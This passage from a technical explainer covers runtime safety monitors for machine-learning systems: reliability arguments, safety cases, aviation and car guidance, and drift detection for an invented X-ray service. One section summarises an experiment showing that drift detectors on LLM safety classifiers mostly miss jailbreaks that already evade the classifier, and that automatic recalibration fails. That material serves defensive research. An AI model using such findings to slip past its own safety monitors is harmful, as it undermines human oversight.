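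The rule works only if the testing meets conditions set out in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012). The test cases must occur with the same probabilities as in real use, and the testers need a sound way to tell whether each result is correct. The simulations by He and Schumann don't meet the first condition, by design. Their software uses earlier results to choose the next run, concentrating on conditions near the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour. This finds failures efficiently, but engineers can't calculate a failure rate from a string of successes chosen this way. For that, they would have to draw the runs at random from realistic conditions. At about 3 minutes a run, 3,000 runs would take 150 hours and, if none failed, would support a claim that the failure rate is less than 1 in 1,000.

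Littlewood and Rushby think that testing can give credible evidence for failure probabilities down to about 1 in 10,000, which takes 30,000 trials without a failure. Software that could cause the loss of an airliner should be far more reliable, failing no more than once in a billion flight hours. This figure assumes a fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10 million hours in total. If each aircraft has ten critical systems with ten possible catastrophic failures each, and none should happen in the fleet's lifetime, each failure can occur only about once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or 10,000 years of flying by the same fleet.

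### Why failure rates cannot be multiplied

Multiplying the modest failure rates of two components can avoid such long tests, but the result is correct only if the components fail independently. Suppose a model makes a dangerous error in 1 of 1,000 cases and a monitor fails in 1 of 100. Multiplying the rates gives 1 undetected error in 100,000 cases. If the monitor actually misses half of the model's errors, the true rate is 1 in 2,000, which is 50 times as high.

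Suppose that 2 in every 1,000 images are hard to read, perhaps because the heart hides part of the lung. The model misreads half of these and none of the others. The monitor also fails on half of the hard images but on only about 0.9% of the others, so it fails on about 1 in 100 images overall. Even if the model and monitor fail independently among the hard images, both will fail on a quarter of them, or 1 in 2,000 of all images.

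In experiments, separately developed programs did not fail independently. Littlewood and Rushby's explanation is that when one program fails, the case is more likely to be difficult, so the other is more likely to fail too. The probability that both fail is the product of their failure rates plus the covariance between the difficulty of cases for one program and their difficulty for the other. In the example, the product is 0.00001 and the covariance is 0.00049, so multiplying the failure rates leaves out nearly all of the probability that both fail. In practice, engineers rarely know the covariance.

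Using two different programs can still help a great deal, but nobody can calculate how much from separate tests. The X-ray group avoids this problem by testing the monitor on the model's own misses. The resulting catch rate already includes the effect of any difficulties the two share. This approach requires enough errors to test on, and a very reliable model may make too few.

### The argument for a simple monitor

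Littlewood and Rushby proposed a way around the problem for a monitor so simple that it may have no faults. The idea arose from the difficulty of assessing the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The main system has about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody could plausibly claim that so much code was faultless, so the system was required to fail on no more than 1 in 1,000 demands (occasions when the reactor needs to shut down). The second system is hard-wired and much simpler.

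Their argument runs as follows:

1. Let p(A) be the probability that the complex system fails on a randomly chosen demand.
2. Let p(B) be the probability that the simple system is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail.
3. If the simple system is perfect, the two can never fail together.
4. If it is imperfect, assume the worst, that it fails every time the complex system does.
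5. The simple system either has a flaw or does not, whatever demand comes next. A failure of the complex system on one demand therefore does not change p(B), once both probabilities are known.
6. The probability that both fail is then at most p(A) × p(B).

With p(A) at 1 in 1,000 and p(B) at 1 in 100, the result is 1 in 100,000, as in the faulty calculation. But p(B) is now the probability that the monitor is imperfect, so a value of 1 in 100 means a 99% chance that the monitor will never fail, however long it runs. A monitor that fails in 1% of cases is certainly imperfect, so its p(B) is 1 and it does not lower the result.

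Shared causes of failure reduce the benefit. Both systems may rely on the same sensor, or their designers may have misunderstood the same requirement. Littlewood and Rushby add a term C for the probability of such a cause, which makes the limit C + (1 − C) × p(A) × p(B). If C is 1 in 100,000, the limit roughly doubles to 2 in 100,000. Improving both systems until p(A) and p(B) were each 1 in 10,000 would reduce their product to 1 in 100 million, but the limit would stay at about 1 in 100,000 because of C.

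They then adapt the argument to a monitor that watches a working system and can only raise an alarm. The rate of undetected dangerous failures is at most M + F × p(B), where M is the rate of failures from shared parts, F is the failure rate of the working system, and p(B) is the probability that the monitor is imperfect. Suppose a controller fails once in 10,000 hours, shared sensors cause an undetected failure once in 10 million hours, and the monitor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect. The undetected rate is then at most 2 in 10 million hours, 500 times lower than without a monitor, even though the claim about the monitor is fairly modest.

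#### False alarms and badly chosen checks

Littlewood and Rushby suggest that if a needless alarm could be catastrophic, the chance that the monitor has a flaw that could cause one may have to be as low as 1 in a million. This limit can be less strict if testing shows a low rate of false alarms or if the response to an alarm is milder.

On 12 May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main instrument displays went blank. A monitor was designed to flag any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as physically implausible, and therefore as a sign of a faulty data connection. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor reset the connection, which blanked the displays. The monitor was working as specified, so even a mathematical proof that it met its specification would not have prevented the reset.

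The opposite problem occurred on an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in February 2005. Two engines stopped because the tanks that fed them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer that controlled the pumps could not send its commands. Another component independently monitored the fuel levels, but the warning system ignored its low-fuel alarm unless both control computers had failed, probably to avoid false alarms. Littlewood and Rushby argue that a monitor should have checked how the fuel was distributed among the tanks. This check would have revealed the problem much earlier in the flight and would rarely have raised a needless alarm.

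#### Doubts about the argument

Some audiences were sceptical when Littlewood and Rushby presented the idea, and p(B) is an obvious reason. It quantifies an expert's belief, based on the simplicity of the design, formal proofs and tests without failures. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible, but they admit nobody has experience of assessing them.

Beliefs about the two systems may also be linked. An assessor who sees the complex system fail a test may start to doubt that the engineers understood the requirements for either one. Littlewood and Rushby use C to account for this doubt. In *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*, Littlewood and Povyakalo instead multiply the claims and add the doubts. An assessor who is 95% confident that p(A) is below 1 in 10,000 and 90% confident that p(B) is below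 1 in 10,000 can be at least 85% confident that the combined figure is below 1 in 100 million. In *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extend the argument to a "quasi-perfect" system, which may fail, but so rarely that it hardly differs from a perfect one in practice.

This argument does not work for a learned monitor. The X-ray monitor misses about 40% of the model's errors, so it is not nearly perfect. The argument does suit the rule that sends any child's X-ray straight to a radiologist, because engineers can thoroughly check a few lines of code. But it covers only the code, not whether the dates of birth in the hospital's records are correct.

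### A safety case for the X-ray monitor

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. It brings together test results, hazard analysis and judgements that no single calculation can combine. The University of York's AMLAS method (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) structures the part of the argument about a learned component. Its six stages run from defining the component's safety role to using it in the full system. At each stage, the developers produce evidence and add a claim that the evidence must support.

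Because the X-ray monitor is a learned component, the hospital group can apply the method to it. The main claim could be: "In adult chest X-rays from approved machines, the monitor reduces the number of urgent patients who wait more than 60 minutes, without delaying those whom the model already labels urgent." A short version of the case would look like this:

| AMLAS stage | Claim | Evidence | Doubt to resolve |
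|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | The monitor addresses the hazard of an urgent image labelled routine | Hazard analysis and a drawing of the control structure | Do ward doctors also act on the label? |
| Safety requirements | Catching more than half of the misses within 25 minutes makes a useful difference | Clinicians' review and the time budget | Is the same catch rate enough for every serious condition? |
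| Data | The cases used represent the hospitals' patients and machines | A record of where each case came from | Did radiologists find only the easier misses? |
| Model learning | The chosen monitor and threshold suit the task | Comparison with simpler monitors and other thresholds | Would a rule do as well? |
| Verification | The monitor meets its requirements on cases that its developers have not used | Replay of past misses | Do most of the caught cases come from one machine? |
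| Deployment | The monitor works in the live service and staff respond in time | Fault tests, shadow mode and limited release | Will staff respond as well after a year of false alarms? |

The last column is an addition to the AMLAS stages. It makes the case more useful to a reviewer, because if an argument has no open doubts, probably nobody has looked for them.

A team can easily forget the second half of the main claim. If the 3 hours a day that a radiologist spends on alarms make the 18 correctly labelled urgent patients wait longer, the monitor could do more harm than good while meeting its own requirements. The group therefore needs waiting times for both sets of patients from before and after the limited release. The case should also state that about 0.8 urgent patients a day will still wait in the ordinary queue, so that whoever approves the monitor knowingly accepts that number.

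### What aviation and car guidance asks of monitors

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published some of the most specific guidance on monitoring machine learning. Issue 02 of its concept paper, from March 2024, covers systems that assist people or work with them under human oversight. In it, EASA asks an applicant to design the system so that it can monitor:

- whether its inputs stay within the operating domain, both in their range and in their statistical distribution
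- whether its outputs stay within the expected performance limits
- whether its confidence in each output, based on measurements or an estimate of uncertainty, stays high enough.

The applicant also has to make sure the system's data are recorded, including the results of these checks. Recording should start automatically, no later than the system does. The records should contain enough detail to establish the nature, time and severity of each deviation, reconstruct the inputs and outputs around it, and follow trends. EASA distinguishes three uses for the data: the airline's own safety management, the developer's continuing assessment of the product, and official accident investigations. The X-ray group would benefit from the same division, because it needs different records to manage staff workload than the provider needs to find a fault in the model.

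These objectives set no minimum catch rate or maximum false-alarm rate, and *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA does not prescribe the tools or processes for meeting them. A box monitor, an ensemble or a set of rules could all help meet them, but the applicant has to argue, again through a safety case, that the choice is good enough. In a paper for regulators in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) suggests asking whether the validation evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, and how it connects to the safety assessment.

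EASA is also revising the guidance, and released a proposed Issue 03 on 3 June 2026, with comments due by 12 August. EASA (2026) says that it adds techniques such as reinforcement learning and covers advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent. EASA is developing binding rules separately. In November 2025, it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act, and AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to apply them to individual areas of aviation.

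For cars, the closest equivalent is ISO/PAS 8800, which the International Organization for Standardization published in December 2024. It builds on ISO 26262, which covers faults in vehicle electronics, and ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera dazzled by low sun. ISO/PAS 8800 calls for an assurance argument much like a safety case. A runtime monitor is one design measure developers can use to compensate for a model's weaknesses. They have to trace the monitor's requirements back to those of the vehicle, provide evidence that it meets them, and keep checking the argument once the cars are on the road. ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, which ranks below a full international standard.

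### The objection that safety cases invite confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, who co-wrote the STPA handbook, has criticised safety cases because people whose job is to show that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and explain away the rest. She argues that safety engineers should instead try to show that the system is unsafe, as they do in a hazard analysis.

A British military accident supports her concern. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Engineers had completed a safety case for the aircraft the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the people involved had treated the safety case as paperwork because they assumed that an aircraft that had flown for 30 years was safe. A hospital could make the same mistake by assuming that a model is safe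 because it has run for two years without a reported incident, when nobody may have looked for its misses.

Defenders of safety cases reply that bias affects any form of assessment, including checklists, and that a written argument at least exposes its assumptions to other people. Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter, focusing them on the main risks and renaming them "risk cases". Other defenders want authors to record the strongest reasons each claim might be false, and want an independent reviewer to try to refute the case.

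The reply is persuasive only if the deployer does these things. For the X-ray monitor, the group can fix the criteria for each test stage before seeing any results, so nobody can lower the minimum catch rate after a disappointing month. It can also give a radiologist who did not choose the product a week to search for urgent images that the monitor misses, and publish the findings alongside the safety case.

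As a further safeguard, Littlewood and Rushby suggest taking the properties that a monitor checks directly from the safety case. Such a monitor is meant to raise an alarm only when the case is wrong. For instance, the X-ray case assumes that the monitor examines every routine image within 25 minutes. A few lines of code can compare the list of routine images with the list of images the monitor received and report any that are missing.

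## Watching for decay in service

A monitor's test results can go out of date even if nobody modifies the model or the monitor, because both depend on patients, machines, records and staff that keep changing. Harvey (2026) warns in *Sharp focus* that a medical model's decline can go unnoticed for months. A monitor's decline can also go unnoticed for that long.

### How a tested monitor loses its value

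If a hospital installs an X-ray machine that produces darker pictures, brightness limits based on the old machines may flag almost every image from the new one. A learned monitor can fail less visibly, by giving all the darker images slightly lower scores, so that urgent ones no longer reach the alarm threshold.

A change in the mix of patients can cause more false alarms even if neither the model nor the monitor has got worse. Suppose family doctors start sending the invented hospital group 200 more healthy patients a day. The model would label about 180 of their X-rays routine, and the monitor would wrongly flag about 9 of those. A similar problem arises when a vehicle's owner adds a route with signs or backgrounds missing from the data used to tune the monitor.

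Even a simple rule can stop working when its input data changes. The rule that sends children's X-rays straight to a radiologist uses the date of birth. If an update to the records system leaves that field empty for some children, and the rule treats patients with no date of birth as adults, those children's X-rays will no longer go straight to a radiologist, and no error message will appear.

Staff also adapt to the alarms. Technicians who are tired of image-quality alarms may crop their pictures more tightly and cut off the edge of a lung. Alarm fatigue may also slow radiologists' responses, which would reduce protection even if the monitor's catch rate stays at 60%.

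*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* says decay can also come from changes in the codes that hospitals use to record diagnoses. The correct answer can change too. If clinicians decide that a certain finding now needs urgent attention, some "routine" labels become wrong even though the images look the same as before, and no check on images or scores can detect that.

### Telling the model's decay from the monitor's

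When the number of urgent patients who wait too long rises, the model may be making more errors, the monitor may be catching fewer of them, or both. These problems need different repairs, so the group needs to know which has happened. The table shows what the group would see if the model's misses doubled or the monitor's catch rate halved, with the false-alarm rate staying at 5%.

| | Model's misses a day | Catch rate | Flags a day | True alarms a day | Urgent patients missed by both |
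|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As tested | 2 | 60% | 45.3 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Model decays | 4 | 60% | 46.5 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Monitor decays | 2 | 30% | 44.7 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Both decay | 4 | 30% | 45.3 | 1.2 | 2.8 |

The number of flags hardly changes in any row. True alarms are more informative, because a rise suggests that the model has got worse and a fall suggests that the monitor has. But if the model and monitor get worse together, the radiologists see exactly the same alarms as before, while the number of patients missed by both rises from 0.8 to 2.8 a day. Someone would have to read unflagged images to detect that rise.

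Radiologists have to read a random sample of all the images the model labels routine, whether or not the monitor flagged them, to measure how often the model misses something. They can then calculate the monitor's catch rate as the share of those misses that it flagged. The catch rate is harder to measure because it depends on finding the model's errors first.

Replaying a fixed set of old images is much quicker, but it can only show that someone has altered the model or the software that prepares its images. If neither has changed, the model should give the same labels each time, even if it no longer suits today's patients.

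Ground truth also arrives late. For Epic's sepsis model, *Validation is not enough* estimates that hospitals typically wait days to weeks for confirmed diagnoses, which come from billing codes or a review of patients' charts. Transfers to intensive care are known within hours or days, but they depend on each hospital's policy. A deployer can watch other signals every day without ground truth, including missing values, late data, the number of alerts and the time staff take to respond.

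### A control chart for the daily flags

A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) control chart adds up small deviations from normal until they are too large to blame on chance. The X-ray group can use one to watch the number of images that the monitor flags each day:

1. Record the flags over a stable period and calculate the average, m. Here it is 45.3 a day, with a standard deviation of 6.6.
2. Choose the rise that the chart should detect. The group wants to notice a rise to 62 a day.
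3. Set the allowance, k, to about half that rise. Half of 16.7 is about 8.3.
4. Set the limit, h. Five standard deviations is a common choice, which gives 33.
5. Start the running total, S, at 0. Each day, add that day's flags, x, and subtract the average and the allowance. If the result is negative, set it to 0:

S(today) = max(0, S(yesterday) + x − m − k)

6. Investigate when S passes the limit, and reset it to 0 once the cause is known.

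In this example, a new X-ray machine starts work on day 4, and the flags then average 62 a day:

| Day | Flags | Flags minus 53.6 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47 | −6.6 | 0 |
| 2 | 56 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 41 | −12.6 | 0 |
| 4 | 58 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 66 | 12.4 | 16.8 |
| 6 | 59 | 5.4 | 22.2 |
| 7 | 65 | 11.4 | 33.6 |

The chart signals on day 7, about 4 days after the change. The high count on day 2 has no lasting effect because the low count on day 3 cancels it.

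A simpler rule, which signals whenever a single day's count exceeds 65, would detect this rise about as quickly. The CUSUM chart is better at finding small, lasting changes. With an allowance of 2.5 and the same limit, it would detect a rise of only 5 flags a day in about 13 days on average, while the single-day rule would take about two months. At that setting, the chart would also give a false signal about once a year. With the allowance of 8.3, chance alone would trigger it less than once a century, but it would probably never detect a rise of 5.

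These figures assume that only chance affects the daily count. But departments are busier on Mondays than on Sundays, so the group should compare each day with the same day in earlier weeks, or chart the share of routine images that are flagged.

It should run a second chart to detect falls, which adds m − k − x to a running total each day. If the monitor stops flagging anything, this total rises by 37 on the first day, which is enough to pass the limit.

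Charts for individual machines can reveal problems that the overall chart misses. Suppose ten machines each account for about 4.5 flags a day. If one machine's flags double, the overall count rises by less than the allowance, so the overall chart probably won't signal. The machine's own chart would signal in about a week. But false signals add up across charts, so each chart needs a fairly high limit.

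#### What a signal means

The rise to 62 shows that something has changed, but not whether patients are in danger. The new machine may be producing unusual images that the model still reads well. More patients may really be ill because of a pneumonia outbreak. Or the model and the monitor may both be performing poorly.

Extra misses by the model can't alone explain the 17 extra flags unless the number of urgent patients has also risen. Even if the model began to miss all 20 urgent patients, a monitor with a 60% catch rate would flag 12 of them, about 11 more than now. Most of the extra flags are probably false alarms.

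The easiest next step is to split the count of flags by hospital and machine and check for new software or missing data. If nearly all the extra flags come from the new machine, radiologists can read a large sample of its images, including unflagged ones, while the rest of the service continues.

### Auditing the images that nobody flagged

A random audit of unflagged images directly measures how many urgent cases the monitor misses. Each day the monitor leaves about 839 images labeled routine unflagged, and on average 0.8 of them are urgent. If radiologists read a random 50 of these each day, they will find an average of 50 × 0.8 / 839 = 0.048 missed cases a day, or about one every 21 days.

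One missed case is weak evidence of decay, because the group already expects some misses. If the monitor's catch rate fell by half, the audit would find a missed case about every 12 days instead of every 21. The group would need about ten months of auditing to have an 80% chance of telling that difference from bad luck.

The signals that arrive in days are ambiguous, and the evidence that could resolve them takes months. Deployers should act on the early signals without waiting for that evidence, for instance by using the chart to decide where to concentrate the audit. Reading every image from one suspect machine for two weeks will reveal more about that machine than reading 50 a day from the whole group of machines.

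The group can also find more missed cases with the same number of readings by favouring images that scored just below the threshold. Suppose half of the missed urgent images are among the 100 highest-scoring unflagged ones. If radiologists read 25 of those and 25 of the rest, they will find a missed case about every 9 days. They then have to weight the results, since each image read from the larger group represents about 30 images and each from the smaller group only 4. They should not drop the low-scoring images altogether, because a decaying monitor may be giving low scores to the images it should flag.

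If radiologists eventually report every routine image, their reports provide many more cases than the audit. But those reports come days later and can be affected by automation bias. The audit's readers should see neither the label nor the score, to avoid the same bias.

There is little agreed practice for detecting decay in service. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, a review of 39 sources, found only one guideline on monitoring, which gave limited advice on measures and statistics. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, still lists as open questions which measures should trigger action and how to audit a model when ground truth is late or scarce.

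### When acting on alerts changes the outcomes

An alert that works can make its model look less accurate than it is. Suppose a hospital uses a model to warn staff about patients who are likely to deteriorate. Of 1,000 patients, 100 would deteriorate if nobody acted. The model flags 160 patients, including 80 of those 100. Staff treat the flagged patients early and prevent 60 of the 80 deteriorations.

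| | If nobody had acted | In the hospital's records |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorated | 80 | 20 |
| Unflagged patients who deteriorated | 20 | 20 |
| Share of deteriorating patients flagged | 80% | 50% |
| Share of alerts that were true | 50% | 12.5% |

Anyone who judges the model by these records will conclude that it misses half the patients who deteriorate and that seven out of eight alerts are false. The model looks worse as staff respond better, and if they prevented all 80 deteriorations, it would seem to have caught nobody.

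The distortion can also hide real decay. Suppose the model later flags only 60 of the 100 patients, and overworked staff prevent only 30% of those deteriorations. The records would then show 42 flagged and 40 unflagged patients who deteriorated. The model would appear to catch 51% of cases, almost the same as before, although its true figure had fallen from 80% to 60%. In this case the problem would still be visible in the total number of patients who deteriorated, which would have risen from 40 to 82.

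Hospital policy also distorts recorded outcomes. *Validation is not enough* points out that records of deterioration depend on hospital capacity. If doctors count a transfer to intensive care as deterioration, the figures will miss some very ill patients when the unit is full.

X-ray triage avoids part of this problem because opening an image sooner does not change what it shows. But alarms can still affect which misses radiologists notice. The monitor flags 1.2 of the 2 misses a day. If radiologists recognise all of those but notice only half of the other 0.8 when they reach them in the ordinary queue, the records will contain 1.6 misses a day, and the monitor will seem to catch 75% of misses instead of 60%.

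#### Possible remedies

The safest remedy is to choose a ground truth that the alert cannot affect. For X-rays, this can be an independent second reading of the image, but for patient deterioration there may be no such measure.

A hospital can instead count early treatment as an outcome, so that an alert still counts as correct if the patient needed urgent treatment but did not deteriorate. But alerts also prompt unnecessary treatment. If staff treated all 160 flagged patients, every alert would look correct.

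Another approach is to correct the figures for the effect of treatment. If good evidence shows that early treatment prevents 75% of deteriorations, the 20 recorded among flagged patients would have been 20 / 0.25 = 80 without treatment. This estimate depends on the accuracy of that evidence. If treatment actually prevented 70%, there would have been about 67 deteriorations without it, and if it prevented 80%, there would have been 100.

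Randomly withholding some alerts gives the clearest answer but is the hardest option to justify ethically. If the hospital withheld a tenth of its alerts, 16 flagged patients would get no warning, and about 6 of them would deteriorate in a way staff could have prevented. Sixteen patients would also be too few for a precise estimate. Withholding alerts might be acceptable for borderline scores or minor harms, with an ethics committee's approval, but probably not for sepsis.

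The remaining option is to compare wards that receive alerts with wards that do not have them yet. The hospital can do this during a gradual release at no extra risk, as long as it chooses the order of the wards at random. The comparison is no longer possible once every ward has the system, so the hospital should save the results, along with those from shadow mode, as a baseline for later years.

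### An experiment on drift in safety classifiers

Software can automatically check for drift and try to adjust the monitor when it finds any. Leong (2026) tested both ideas in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, using monitors that classify whether a prompt to a language model is harmful.

Leong tested four classifiers: two small models, DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, with 86 million parameters each, and two larger ones, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, with 8 and 9 billion. Each test fed a classifier 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 changed ones. The changed prompts were of five kinds: rephrased harmful prompts, prompts in mixed languages, long texts wrapped around harmful passages, publicly known attempts to get round safety rules ("jailbreaks"), and prompts with an attack text added at the end. Leong ran each pairing of classifier and change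 with 20 random orderings and two settings, for a total of 800 configurations.

The drift detector compares the classifier's most recent scores with its scores at the start:

D = maxₓ |F(x) − F₀(x)|

Here F(x) is the share of the last 100 or 200 scores that are no higher than x, and F₀(x) is the same share among the first 100 or 200. If 90% of the early scores were below 0.1 but only 60% of the recent ones are, D is at least 0.3. To set the alarm threshold, Leong ran the detector on 50 sequences of harmless prompts, recorded the largest D in each, and chose a value that 97% of those largest D values did not exceed.

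The detector passed in 694 of the 800 configurations (86.8%). To pass, it had to raise an alarm after the change and stay quiet on a separate harmless sequence. It eventually detected the change in all 800, so every failure was a false alarm. With the shorter window of 100 scores, it took about 40 prompts on average to react.

The detection delay depended on both the classifier and the type of change. Detecting the rephrasing took 28 prompts with DeBERTa and 86 with ShieldGemma, while detecting the added attack text took 37 with DeBERTa and 28 with ShieldGemma. A deployer therefore can't assume that a drift detector tuned on one classifier will work as well on another.

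These results are encouraging only for large, sudden changes. Nearly all the prompts went from harmless to harmful at a single point, which seldom happens in real use. Leong also notes that the test measures changes in scores, not losses of accuracy. In a simulation where only some prompts changed, the detector reliably detected the shift only when about 20% of prompts were different. A CUSUM chart could detect a shift in 4% of prompts, but it took about 930 prompts to do so.

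False alarms may be a bigger obstacle. When Leong replaced the uniform harmless prompts with a mixture that included code, creative writing and long conversations, the detector's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% of sequences. Resetting the threshold on the mixture lowered the rate to 2.6%. The CUSUM results on mixed traffic were contradictory, with false alarms on every sequence in one run and on about 7% in another.

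The detector also usually misses the attacks that matter most, the ones that get past the classifier. Leong collected 22 attacks that DeBERTa had wrongly given low scores, and the detector monitoring DeBERTa's scores missed them in 38 of 40 runs. Such attacks get the same low scores as harmless inputs, so the scores look normal.

#### Where recalibration failed

After an alarm, Leong tried to restore the classifiers' reliability without new ground truth. Conformal calibration relies on past cases resembling new ones. Leong's method extends it to situations where that resemblance is lost, by giving more weight to the past cases most like the new inputs. The weights come from a simple statistical model that learns to tell old inputs from new ones using the classifier's internal representation of each prompt.

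The aim was a set of possible answers that contains the correct one 90% of the time. The table gives the results for rephrased prompts, calculated from the published differences:

| Classifier | Before the change | After the change | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 91% | 39.5% | 78.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 88% | 36.5% | 37% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 89% | 17.5% | 19% |
| ShieldGemma | 91.5% | 19% | 19.5% |

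Recalibration failed almost completely on Text-Moderation, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. Each prompt's representation contains between 768 and 4,096 numbers, enough for the statistical model to separate old prompts from new ones perfectly. As a result, no old prompt was rated as similar to the new ones, and all of them received the minimum weight. Because the weights were equal, recalibration changed almost nothing. Even DeBERTa improved by only 2 percentage points on the prompts with added attack text.

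A deployer can detect this failure by calculating the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², where w is the weight of each past case. When the weights differ, it is smaller than the number of past cases. In the failed tests it was 300 out of 300. Just after a drift alarm, a value that high suggests that the weights are useless, although it is usually a good sign at other times.

On the jailbreak prompts, compressing each representation to 32 numbers raised the share of correct sets from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard 3 and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. With 128 numbers, both classifiers failed again. Leong did not check whether compression also restores reliability after the other changes, or how often the recalibrated classifiers avoided an error by declining to choose an answer.

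The paper is a preprint by a single researcher, covers 800 of the 3,600 planned configurations, and corrects nineteen points in its previous version. All the past cases used for recalibration were harmless and all the new ones were harmful, which is an unusually hard test. Still, the failure on three classifiers is a strong reason not to let software recalibrate a monitor without human oversight. Someone should test the recalibrated monitor on recent cases with known answers before relying on it.

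### Who is watching after launch

Someone has to do that check, and hospitals may not have assigned anyone. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none of the studies reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after launch. The reviewers proposed a six-point checklist that runs from design to maintenance.

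The headline overstates the finding. A project may have had oversight that its study did not mention, particularly if the study was written soon after launch. Twelve studies is also a small sample. Even if it were random, finding no reports of formal oversight would be consistent with up to about 22% of such projects reporting it. Yesil does not name the review, which makes its methods hard to check.

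Healthcare organisations seem to put their money and attention into launching AI tools rather than checking them afterwards. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, states that most clinical AI tools are never systematically re-evaluated once in use, and that monitoring is rarely funded and even more rarely compulsory. TechTarget's *AI testing, validation common but inconsistent across healthcare providers* reports interviews with 27 US health leaders in May and June 2026. Of those whose organisations had bought AI tools, 92% said they had evaluated them, but 11 of the 27 named budget, time or staffing as a main obstacle to their AI plans.

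*Healthcare AI Governance Needs Post Launch Control* recommends a named owner for each tool, a visible way for clinicians to raise concerns, and a log of when they override the tool. These measures cost little. In the X-ray service, a radiologist who notices three odd labels from the same machine in one morning may spot a problem before it shows on the chart, but this helps only if there is someone to report it to.

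### Health checks and what they cost

The owner also needs a routine for checking the monitor itself. The times below are estimates for the invented service, with 4 minutes for each X-ray that a radiologist reads:

| Check | What it can reveal | Staff time |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the list of routine images with the list the monitor received, every hour | Images that the monitor never examined | 5 minutes a day |
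| Send a stored image that should raise an alarm, four times a day | A detector that has stopped, or alarms that do not arrive | 5 minutes a day |
| Look for missing fields, late data and new software versions | An altered data feed | 5 minutes a day |
| Review the CUSUM charts for the group and each machine | A change in images, patients, the model or the monitor | 10 minutes a day |
| Measure the time from each alarm to a radiologist opening the image | Staff who respond more slowly | 30 minutes a week |
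| Mix five known urgent images into the flagged ones | Radiologists who no longer recognise urgent cases | 20 minutes a day |
| Audit 50 random unflagged images | A fall in the catch rate | 200 minutes a day |
| Replay a fixed set of old images | Unannounced changes to the software | 2 hours a month |

Together these take a little over 4 hours a day, more than the 3 hours radiologists spend on the alarms. The audit accounts for nearly four-fifths of those 4 hours. A group that budgets only for answering alarms will have less than half the time it needs.

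Technical staff can do the first four checks in a total of 25 minutes a day. These checks would catch a monitor that has stopped running, a broken feed or a sudden change within hours or days, so no deployer should skip them. But they can't detect that a monitor has stopped recognising collapsed lungs if it still runs without errors.

Abolishing the audit would therefore be a mistake, though the group can shrink it. Auditing 20 images a day would take 80 minutes a day and find a missed case about every 52 days. That is too slow to detect most changes, but the results would give a useful estimate over a few years if the service stayed the same. A better way to save time is to use the audit reading as the patient's final report, so that a radiologist does not have to read the image again when it reaches the front of the queue.

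## Updating the model and the monitor

A monitor's catch rate applies only to the model version it was measured on, because a new version makes different errors. Deployers therefore have to version and test the model and the monitor as a pair. In the invented X-ray service, the pair also includes the alarm threshold, the software that prepares the images and the rule that places flagged images in the worklist. Changing any of these creates a new pair, and the hospital group's logs should show which pair handled each image.

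Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, used a simulated car to test a shortcut for assessing updated models, and they call it illusory. The shortcut is to measure the monitor's catch rate once, then multiply each new model's error rate by the share of errors that the monitor misses. This would be much less work than testing each new model together with the monitor.

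### An experiment with a simulated car

Terrosi and colleagues studied a car that a neural network drove through city traffic at up to 50 km/h. They saved the network at five stages of its training, giving five controllers, C1 to C5. A separate monitor used a laser scanner, which the network did not use, to track objects ahead and trigger emergency braking. The monitor involved no machine learning and stayed the same for all five controllers.

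Each controller drove 2,400 trips, which combined 150 starting points with four levels of traffic and four random variations. Each trip first ran without the monitor until the car arrived or crashed. The trip was then replayed exactly, except that the monitor could brake during the last two seconds before any crash. Earlier alerts counted as false alarms but did not affect the car, so the monitor could prevent crashes but not cause them.

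C2 and C5 were the two safest controllers when driving without the monitor:

| Traffic | Crashes per km without the monitor, C2 → C5 | Share of crashes the monitor prevented, C2 → C5 | Crashes per km with the monitor, C2 → C5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 vehicles, 30 pedestrians | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
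| Twice as many of both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

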